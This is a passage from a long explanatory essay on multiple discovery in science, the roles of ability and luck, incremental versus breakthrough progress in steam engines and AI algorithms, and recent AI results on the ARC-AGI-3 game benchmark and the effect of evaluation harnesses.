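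Important protein structures attract more rivals. Structures that teams raced to solve averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Biologists can partly tell in advance which structures will matter. Stein (2021) reports that proteins that looked more promising beforehand drew more competition, and teams finished work on them faster. According to Clancy, the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

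### The chance that someone else would have made the discovery

Even if two people rarely make the same discovery at the same time, someone else might still have made it later. Clancy uses the scooping rates to estimate how likely this is. If the chance that someone else makes a discovery in any given year is p, the chance that nobody does in 20 years is (1 − p)^20.

| Yearly chance that someone else makes it | Chance that nobody does in 20 years |
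|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 10% | 12% |

At 2% or 3% a year, it is more likely than not that nobody will make the discovery within two decades. This result depends on three assumptions:

- *A project takes a year*, so the risk per project is also the risk per year. If it takes two years, the chance that nobody makes the discovery rises to between 74% and 82%.
- *The yearly chance never changes*. In reality, new knowledge may make a missed discovery easier, or the field may move on and make it less likely.
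- *All discoveries are equally likely to have a second discoverer*.

The result also depends on how researchers count scoops. If rivals overtake 8% of protein projects over about two years, the chance that someone else solves a given structure within 20 years is about 57%.

The third assumption is certainly false. Suppose that 90% of discoveries have a 1% yearly chance of a second discoverer and the other 10%, which many people are pursuing, have a 21% chance, so that the average is still 3%. After 20 years, 74% of all the discoveries will still have no second discoverer, compared with 54% in the table, but 99% of those in the popular group will have one. A low average rate of multiples is therefore compatible with it being nearly certain that someone else would make the discoveries many people are pursuing.

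Clancy reaches a similar conclusion. If scientists can see that an idea will be important, many will work on it, and losing one of them makes little difference. Most other ideas have nobody else working on them, so the greatest losses would be ideas that turn out to matter although nobody expected them to. Few people were looking for bacteria in hot springs in the 1960s, when the microbiologist Thomas Brock found a species whose enzyme later made it practical to copy DNA in the laboratory.

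### Scientists cut off from one another

War and politics have sometimes prevented scientists from learning about each other's results for years. If discoveries were inevitable, the separated groups should have kept making the same ones.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85%. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), which compared paper titles and found that the two sides' research grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed areas of mathematics in Moscow that Americans largely neglected. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stumped by a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and learned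 that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

These cases show that one side can miss a discovery for decades even when it is within reach. They don't show that Americans would have failed at Arnold's problems if they had tried them, because the two groups had mostly chosen different problems. Clancy also notes that the end of the Cold War had no obvious effect on the number of mathematics papers or how often people cited them. Perhaps the most important ideas had already spread from one side to the other, or both sides had found them.

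Mathematicians isolated from one another have made some of the same discoveries. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) describes how Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the sequence now called the Bernoulli numbers. Seki's work appeared in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713, after both men had died. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently proved roughly the same theorem about which problems are hard for computers.

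Whitty suggests that several people are likely to make the same discovery independently when a new result makes a problem solvable for many people at once. Around 2003, three separate proofs of the same fact about algebraic structures called Moufang loops appeared, all relying on a theorem from 1987. A second proof is much less likely if the proof needs long and difficult methods that few people have mastered. So the number of people who can use the available knowledge matters too.

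### Whether breakthroughs come in multiples

Li and colleagues think breakthroughs are inevitable "under the right intellectual conditions", even though ordinary papers may not be. Instead of looking for multiples by hand, they used citations from 40 million journal articles. Their method relies on the disruption index:

D = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the new paper and at least one of its references, and C is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only its references, D is 0.4. A high D suggests that the new paper has displaced the work it built on, as light bulbs displaced candles.

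Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2. They counted papers as multiples if they had displaced the same most-cited reference. Merton's model, as they describe it, predicts a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups almost never occur. They instead found a long-tailed distribution, with many small groups and a few very large ones. Merton's cases, Simonton's cases and the protein data had the same shape.

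Of Merton's 264 multiples, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had four or more. A Poisson distribution that matches the counts for two and three discoverers predicts only about 13 with four or more. The long tail therefore seems real, and it is what one would expect if a few discoveries attract many researchers while most attract hardly any.

But two papers can displace the same reference without making the same discovery. Li and colleagues give the example of John Nash's 1951 paper on games, which displaced von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for dividing a group's winnings also built on that book, but it is a different discovery from Nash's. Li and colleagues report that 62% of highly disruptive papers share a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5% for random pairs. Sharing a field shows that the papers are related, but a field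 such as molecular biology contains thousands of separate problems.

The method also doesn't check whether the discoverers worked independently. Li and colleagues count the 1953 papers on DNA by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling as a multiple discovery, even though Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data and the two papers came out in the same issue of *Nature*.

The index can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) gives the example of a subatomic particle that two teams announced on the same day in November 1974. The teams cited each other's papers, so later papers that cited both seemed to be citing a paper along with its reference. This lowered one team's score from 0.80 to −0.64, among the lowest of all papers.

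Kim and colleagues instead looked for pairs of papers from the same year that later researchers used in very similar ways. They checked 80 highly cited physics papers found this way. Thirty-four were independent multiples, and in another 30 the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers. Citation patterns can help researchers find possible multiples, but someone still has to read the papers to confirm them.

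Even a perfect list of multiples wouldn't show that breakthroughs are inevitable, because it would include only breakthroughs that somebody made. We would also need to know how many possible breakthroughs nobody has made.

### Luck within a career

Circumstance also affects which scientists become famous. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) analysed the careers of nearly 2,900 physicists and many scientists in other fields, and found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other paper they published. Great papers tend to come fairly early in a career mainly because scientists publish the most then.

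Their model has two factors:

citations after ten years = Q × p

Q is specific to each scientist and stays about the same throughout a career. The other factor, p, is different for each paper, and all scientists draw it from the same distribution. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so we can compare how much each factor varies. The estimated variance of the logarithm is about 0.2 for Q and 0.9 for p, so the scientist's personal factor accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between individual papers.

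Suppose Ana's Q is twice Ben's. If we pick one paper by each of them, Ana's will have more citations about 69% of the time. If they each write 40 papers, her most-cited paper will have more citations than his about 87% of the time. If they had the same Q but Ana wrote 40 papers and Ben wrote ten, she would have an 80% chance of writing the most-cited of the 50 because she made more attempts. One great paper is therefore weak evidence of exceptional ability, and it takes a long series of them to provide strong evidence.

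But Q includes anything that raises a scientist's citations throughout a career, such as a famous university or a popular field, so we can't equate it with ability. The races Hill and Stein studied show how much reputation can matter. When a well-known laboratory beat a less-known one to a structure, it received 65% of the two papers' citations. When the less-known laboratory won, it received only 46%, although the structures were about equally good on two technical measures. Similarly, p isn't pure luck, because one of a scientist's ideas may be much better than the others.

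Sinatra and colleagues measured Q from people's work in their chosen fields, so a stable Q doesn't tell us whether a great physicist would have been a great biologist. They also studied only people with long careers, so they have no Q for anyone who never became a scientist.

### Talent that goes unused

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patent and tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children of parents in the top 1% by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children of parents with below-median incomes.

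Among children in New York City, differences in third-grade mathematics scores, from when pupils are eight or nine, explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children in who became an inventor. High scorers were much more likely to become inventors, but mainly if their families were well off. A test at that age is a crude measure of inventive talent, so ability could explain somewhat more of the gap than the scores do. But the scores also reflect advantages that richer children have already had, which would make ability look more important than it is.

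Where children grow up also affects what they invent. Among people living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent computer technology, while those who grew up in Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, were especially likely to patent medical devices. Girls were more likely to invent in a particular field of technology if they grew up near women who did, but growing up near male inventors had no such effect.

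This finding is some of the best evidence that skill transfers between fields. Children in Minneapolis are unlikely to be born with a special gift for medical devices, so many of them could presumably have invented computer technology if they had grown up in California. But the finding concerns ordinary patents and choices made early in life, so it doesn't show that a great inventor could have been equally great in any field, or could switch fields at fifty.

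Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, used a better measure of exceptional talent, scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They followed people who had competed as teenagers between 1981 and 2000. Each additional point, out of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics publications later in life. Yet competitors from low-income countries published 34% less than competitors from high-income countries with the same score, and their work received 56% fewer citations. The publication gap is roughly as large as the one associated with a 16-point difference in score.

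Some of the missing mathematicians may have done excellent work as engineers or in business, so the study measures lost mathematics, not necessarily lost achievement. On the other hand, it includes only teenagers who reached the Olympiad, so it probably misses equally gifted children whose schools had no good mathematics teacher.

### How many people could have done it

The talent studies suggest a way to reconcile the roles of ability and circumstance. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) admits that a discovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. He says we usually know who succeeded, but not how many others tried and failed or how able they were.

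Suppose a problem is ready to be solved, and everyone able to work on it has an independent 5% chance of solving it within ten years. If there are 100 such people, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%, so the discovery is almost inevitable and luck largely determines who makes it. If there are only three, the chance falls to 14%. Better schools or more research jobs could raise the number from three to 100 without making anyone more talented.

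Circumstance can therefore explain much of when and where a discovery happens, and which of the people capable of making it does so first. Ability helps determine who those people are. In famous cases where people made the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, they were usually exceptionally able.

Merton thought a genius does the work of many lesser scientists. In the example, someone with a 50% chance of solving the problem would be worth about 14 of the others. Merton's main case was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who took part in at least 32 multiples. Other people also made every one of those discoveries, so none depended on him, but it took some 30 other scientists to match what he had done alone.

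## How much breakthroughs consist of small steps

Many useful techniques have no known discoverer because they built up through small improvements that nobody recorded. Counting discoverers overlooks this because it treats each discovery as a single step. If most progress is like this, a field needs many competent people who know it well more than it needs a few minds that could excel anywhere. The economist Robin Hanson bases forecasts of AI partly on this view, as a later section explains. History supports it for much of technology, though a few large ideas also account for a good part of the measured gains.

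### Inherited technique

Henrich's argument that people depend on inherited knowledge draws on several expeditions like Franklin's. In one, Robert Burke and William Wills set out from Melbourne in 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. On the way back, Burke, Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha gave the men fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo, until Burke drove them off with a gun.

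The three men then found the fern and made their own flour. They ate plenty of it and grew weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha's preparation methods, such as rinsing the flour with a lot of water, probably removed most of the danger. Burke and Wills died. King went to the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived.

The explorers had found the right plant and only needed to learn how to prepare it. They had a few weeks to work it out while starving, whereas the ancestors of the Yandruwandha had thousands of years. So the case is good evidence that people depend on inherited technique, but weaker evidence about how anyone came up with the technique.

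*The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others* says that cumulative culture requires people to copy techniques accurately and sometimes improve them. Accurate copying works like a ratchet, preserving each improvement until the next one comes. Henrich and others go further and say that the people who make the improvements often don't understand them, as at Cooper Creek, where nobody knew about vitamins.

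### Improving a wheel without understanding it

ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don’t understand what they are doing?* (2019) describes an experiment in France in which Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and colleagues tested this idea. Students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible settings. The students were arranged in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in the chain.

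The wheel spins up faster if its weights are close to the centre, and it gets a better start if they are unevenly placed so that the wheel is top-heavy at first. After their five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The average speed on a student's last try rose from 124 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 146 for the fifth. The highest possible speed was about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap. Scores on the test of understanding didn't rise (4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth).

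In 14 more chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Speeds rose about as much as before. Most theories were incomplete or irrelevant, and only six of the 56 inherited theories covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the second one worse, apparently because they stopped trying settings that would have taught them about the second.

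Other researchers have criticised the experiment on several grounds:

- *The test had a trap.* For each pair, students could also answer "no difference", which was always wrong. François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon repeated the experiment with longer tests that left this option out, and found that understanding did rise along the chains, as *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* recounts.
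- *The test measured the wrong skill.* Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran 18 chains in Gothenburg. Speeds rose again, and so did the quality of the students' written theories over the first four places in the chain. Students with better theories also built faster wheels, but their scores on the ten pairs were unrelated to either. Högberg and colleagues conclude that practice at building wheels isn't practice at comparing pictures of them.
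- *The students didn't search blindly.* Olivier Morin, who studies cultural evolution, points out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that they avoided settings that would obviously slow the wheel down.

The first criticism is weaker than it looks because a wrong option lowers the first student's score as well as the fifth's, though it does make the test less sensitive. Högberg and colleagues also removed the option, kept the same ten pairs, and found only a slight rise. Their evidence from written theories has a separate problem, since each student had read the previous student's theory and could have copied the good parts.

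Morin's point seems right. A chain had 25 tries at a problem with more than 20,000 settings, and even the first students reached 80% of the top speed, so they must have had some useful intuitions. Also, no student took all 25 tries alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from passing results between people and how much from having more tries.

The students were also adjusting a machine somebody else had designed. They could move the weights but couldn't replace the wheel with a sledge. The result is good evidence that people can refine a design without fully understanding it, but it isn't evidence about where new designs come from.

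### The steam engine

The steam engine is a better test because it had both new designs and long periods of refinement, and engineers measured the results. They used "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot per bushel of coal.

Thomas Newcomen built the first widely used engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston into the vacuum. The steam for the next stroke had to reheat the cold cylinder, which wasted most of the coal.

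For decades nobody changed this basic design. John Smeaton then improved it by building a small model and varying one part at a time. William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* (1844) credits him with raising the duty of the ordinary engine by 40% or 50%.

James Watt, a maker of scientific instruments, came to the problem when the University of Glasgow asked him to repair a model of Newcomen's engine. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. This more than doubled the duty. The table gives figures for the best engine at each stage. The last column assumes that a bushel of good coal gives off about 900 million foot-pounds of heat.

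| Engine | Duty (millions) | Gain on the row above | Share of the coal's heat put to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 15 engines near Newcastle, 1769 | 7.4 | | 0.8% |
| Smeaton, 1772 | 9.5 | 1.3 times | 1% |
| Watt, 1776 | 21.6 | 2.3 times | 2.4% |
| Best of Watt's time, 1790s | 27 | 1.25 times | 3% |
| Best in Cornwall, 1835 | 91.7 | 3.4 times | 10% |

Altogether, the duty rose about twelvefold. If every doubling counts equally, the separate condenser accounted for about a third of the improvement and the later work in Cornwall for about half.

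When Watt inspected the best engine of his time, at the Herland mine in Cornwall, he called it perfect and said nobody should expect further improvement. Average engines were well below that standard. According to Pole, the average duty of Watt's engines in Cornwall was 19.6 million in 1793 and still only 19.3 million in 1812.

Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, partly blames slow progress on steam engines on Watt's patent, which covered so much that other engineers couldn't develop their own improvements until it expired in 1800. For a decade after that, the mine owners were content to save the patent fees. Then in 1811 they began to publish monthly reports on the design and performance of each engine, so that every engineer could see what worked best. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a new type of high-pressure engine that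 let in steam for only part of the stroke and left it to expand for the rest.

It is hard to say whether Cornish engines improved because of Trevithick's idea of using high-pressure steam or because of later refinement. His idea produced no sudden leap, since the best engine of 1813 did no better than Watt's best. Over the next 30 years engineers raised the pressure, cut off the steam earlier, enlarged the boilers and stopped heat from leaking away. Pole, whom Nuvolari quotes, thought these improvements came so gradually that nobody could say "precisely when, how, or by whom" each was made. But without high-pressure steam, the engineers would have had much less to refine.

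Watt's contribution was also more than a single idea. Eleven years passed between his idea and his first commercial engines, partly because he needed a more accurate cylinder than anyone could make until John Wilkinson invented a new boring machine.

The Cornish engineers made these gains without a correct theory of heat. In 1838 a critic named G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, and argued that the Cornish figures must be exaggerated. The best engine that year reached 84 million. Nuvolari says in *Data for engineering design* that pooled records took the place of theory by letting engineers compare many designs and build on the best.

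This resembles the wheel experiment, except that the engineers were experts who thought hard about each change. They also took out few patents, so studying progress by counting patents misses work like theirs. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9% before 1813 to less than 1% afterwards, when its engines improved the most.

### A search for sudden jumps

The steam engine is only one case, and a famous one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know how often a technology leaps ahead of its trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures of technological progress, such as the tallest building and the fastest way to cross the Atlantic.

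It measured a jump by how many years early the progress arrived:

jump = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly progress − years since the last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, or a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new value departed from it. For trends that grew by a steady percentage, it calculated the jump using that percentage.

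By this standard Watt's condenser was probably not a large jump. If the best duty doubled in the 60 years between Newcomen and Smeaton, which is a rough guess, a further rise of 2.3 times would take about 72 years at the same rate. It came after four years, so it was about 68 years ahead of the trend.

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses possible causes of each.

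| Event | What jumped | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Start of a rapid series of pyramids |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | One engineer's ambition |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Electricity replaced ships |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | The first cable had failed |
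| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude | Germany wanted to frighten Paris |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Aircraft finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | New design theory, valuable site |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | New physics, huge spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon's crossing | Rockets finally had the range |
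| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | New class of materials |

Large jumps are therefore rare, but they supplied 14% of all the progress in an average trend. Both this figure and the 32% are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2019) looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and it describes its cases as heavily skewed in this way. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, judged that 12 had "big" jumps and guessed that about a third of those would meet the stricter standard, which would be 8% of the technologies surveyed.

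A measure can also jump without a leap of insight. Aircraft got faster gradually, but their speed didn't count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were several times as fast as ships. The *Great Eastern* existed mainly because someone decided to build an enormous ship, and it lost money for years. Only a few of the ten events, most clearly nuclear weapons and the superconductor, followed directly from a scientific discovery.

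Some important ideas also caused no jump in progress. Penicillin didn't cause one in reducing American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the program that persuaded researchers in 2012 to use large neural networks for recognising images, didn't cause one in image recognition when AI Impacts measured it by error rate. But AlexNet is a weak test, because the trend before it covered only two years of competitions, which had already seen fast progress.

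### The rising cost of steady progress

A steady trend may suggest that progress comes easily. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it can take rapidly growing effort to keep a trend steady. They start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping this up came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did at the start, so each researcher's contribution to growth fell to less than an eighteenth of what it had been. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

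The size of the fall depends on measuring progress in percentages. Going from one billion transistors to two billion counts the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000, though it adds a million times as many. Percentages make sense for economic growth, but they don't show that today's researchers accomplish less by every measure.

The finding is consistent with progress through small steps, if people take the easy ones first. The Cornish engines also improved quickly until about 1846 and then much more slowly. But the finding is equally consistent with progress through large ideas, if each one opens up a new set of improvements that researchers gradually use up.

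Breakthroughs may also take more effort. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021) applied a version of the disruption index from the previous section to 25 million papers and 3.5 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed about the same while the total number grew enormously, so scientists were apparently producing as many breakthroughs as before.

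The decline in the average score is open to doubt. A paper whose references are missing from the database gets the highest possible score, because the database can't show later papers citing those references. Such gaps are more common in old records, and Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that these gaps explain most of the decline.

### Large and small innovations in AI

Progress in AI algorithms is easier to break into individual steps than progress in steam engines, because researchers can rebuild an old model and swap in one new feature at a time. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which innovations produced this gain.

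The researchers first tested common improvements on small models, including better ways to adjust a model's parameters and represent word order. Most reduced the computing needed for training by less than half. All the tested changes together, including the move to a new basic design, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the gains partly overlapped.

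Google researchers introduced the new design, the transformer, in 2017. The older design, the LSTM, processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can use all the earlier words directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. They extrapolated the trend to the amounts of computing used in 2023.

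| Innovation | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer in place of LSTM | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the smaller changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

(The shares count every doubling equally, as for the steam engine.)

On these figures, two innovations account for 88% of the gain, and one of them accounts for most of it. The steam engine's gain was much less concentrated, with the condenser supplying about a third.

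The estimate has a serious weakness because it extrapolates from small models, the largest of which had 29 million parameters. The compute budgets of 2023 were around a million times as large as the smallest ones used to fit the trend, so a small error in the trend could greatly change the figure of 352. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two designs' trends 25% larger or smaller, the two big innovations still accounted for most of the gain. But researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so the comparison may be unfair to the older design.

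The three rows multiply to about 3,400, and the earlier estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times that. If many small improvements made up the whole gap, the share of the two big innovations would fall from 88% to 72%. Better training text is one possible explanation for the gap, but the experiments didn't test it. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began to rely on reinforcement learning to make models reason at length.

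The transformer was an enormous step measured by its effect, but it was also mostly a combination of existing parts. Other researchers had published its main ingredient, a method called attention, in 2014, followed in 2015 and 2016 by two techniques that make deep networks easier to train. The Google team's contribution was to build a whole model around attention and drop the step-by-step reading.

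### How a smooth trend can hide a few large ideas

Because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power, a single idea can produce years of smooth progress. Developers' computing budgets have been growing about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern transformer trained on these growing budgets would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM, even if nobody invented anything new. Its efficiency advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at twofold. A forecaster who saw only the comparison with the LSTM might wrongly infer a steady supply of new ideas.

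Averages can hide large steps too. Suppose an industry uses 100 equally important processes, and over 50 years each has one breakthrough, at a random date, that doubles its output. About two breakthroughs happen each year, and each adds 1% of the original output to the total. The industry's output therefore rises fairly smoothly, even though every process improves in a single large step.

The Cornish reports contain a real example. Samuel Grose began insulating the hot parts of his engines in 1826, and over the next two years the duty of the best engine rose by 70%, from 45 million to 77 million. The average for all reported engines rose by only 22%, because most mines were still running older engines.

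## How AI systems perform on unfamiliar tasks and open problems

AI systems can now learn games they have never seen and solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. They still do badly at some other research tasks, such as telling a good proposal from a poor one. At least three explanations fit this pattern, and test scores alone aren't enough to choose between them.

### Games without instructions

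The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Chollet's original puzzles showed the test-taker examples of a rule. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games that come with no rules, instructions or stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. The player has to work out what the moves do and what counts as winning by trying things.

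The Foundation describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures to make earlier knowledge as useless as possible, and assumed players knew only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They considered two games too alike if a single program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Of the 135 games, 110 are secret.

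The score for each level depends on how many actions the system used:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level. A system that needs twice as many actions as that scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Counting actions fits Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning, because each action gives the player more experience of the game.

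When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. If every game had five levels, a system could get that score by finishing only the first level of four of the 55 games used to test commercial models, as efficiently as a person. The Foundation's statement that humans could solve 100% of the games means only that some people solved each game, though it made the gap look enormous. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

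The models caught up within six months. The table combines launch scores, the Foundation's later results and the figures it released on 4 December, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | Standard harness | Maker's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
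| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results table lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. If the standard score is 81.2%, the 97.7% must come from Anthropic's settings. The ranking also depends on the harness, with Fable 5.2 leading on the standard one and GPT-6.2 Astra on the other.

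ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model worked out what the objects in a game did and invented a shorthand for them. One of its plans read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each instruction stood for a coloured mechanism. In a run with OpenAI's settings, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median counts only people who finished the level, so the model compares even more favourably with a typical person. ARC Prize had wrongly expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

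The model used actions efficiently but was expensive to run. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. The human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### What the harness changed

OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too.

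OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The Foundation replied that official scores should leave out such company-specific settings so that models compete on equal terms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Since September, the Foundation has published both kinds of score.

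Situational intelligence, as the first section noted, would lead us to expect a gap between the two, but most of the ability didn't come from the surroundings. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the secret games with a poor memory, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with a good memory on the public games, which are easier. On the standard harness, the score of OpenAI's best model rose from 0.2% in March to 70.3% in November.

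Counting memory as part of a mind's surroundings is also odd, because people keep their memories in their heads. A person who forgot every plan after each move would play badly too, but that wouldn't show that human intelligence lies in the environment. The harness results are therefore good evidence that memory matters, but weaker evidence for the importance of the tools, teachers and culture that Chollet had in mind.

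On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, higher than the 17.5% it scored at the low setting, and 62.7% at the highest setting. It may have done better with reasoning off than at the low setting because a model with no private reasoning writes its reasoning into its replies, which the standard harness keeps. With OpenAI's settings, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level.

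Some harnesses supply a method of investigation as well as memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games this way. This is closer to what people get from culture, because scientists had developed the method the researchers gave the models. The score is weak evidence, though, because harness designers can study the public games, and the researchers reran the games that had gone badly and kept the better result.

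A method that works on one game can fail on another. The Foundation tested a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on a different one. The Foundation concluded that specially built harnesses aren't a useful way to measure progress towards AGI, because success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't.

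The Foundation also runs a competition for systems that work offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.6% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. That system used an open model on a single graphics card and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files for later use. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any one component. The Cornish engineers improved their engines in the same way.

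### Why the Foundation doesn't call this AGI

The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress but not AGI, because the games are much simpler than the real world. Their rules never change, and nothing in them happens by chance. Each game also has a definite goal, whereas a scientist or a shopkeeper often has to decide what the goal should be.

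If an AI system can't learn games that ordinary people learn in minutes, it lacks some part of human intelligence. Such a failure is stronger evidence against a claim of AGI than success would be for one, because a system that learns all the games may still lack other parts.

The Foundation said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so changing the test whenever machines catch up doesn't contradict its original claim. It openly describes the gap it measures as a moving target. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones.

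### Open problems in several fields

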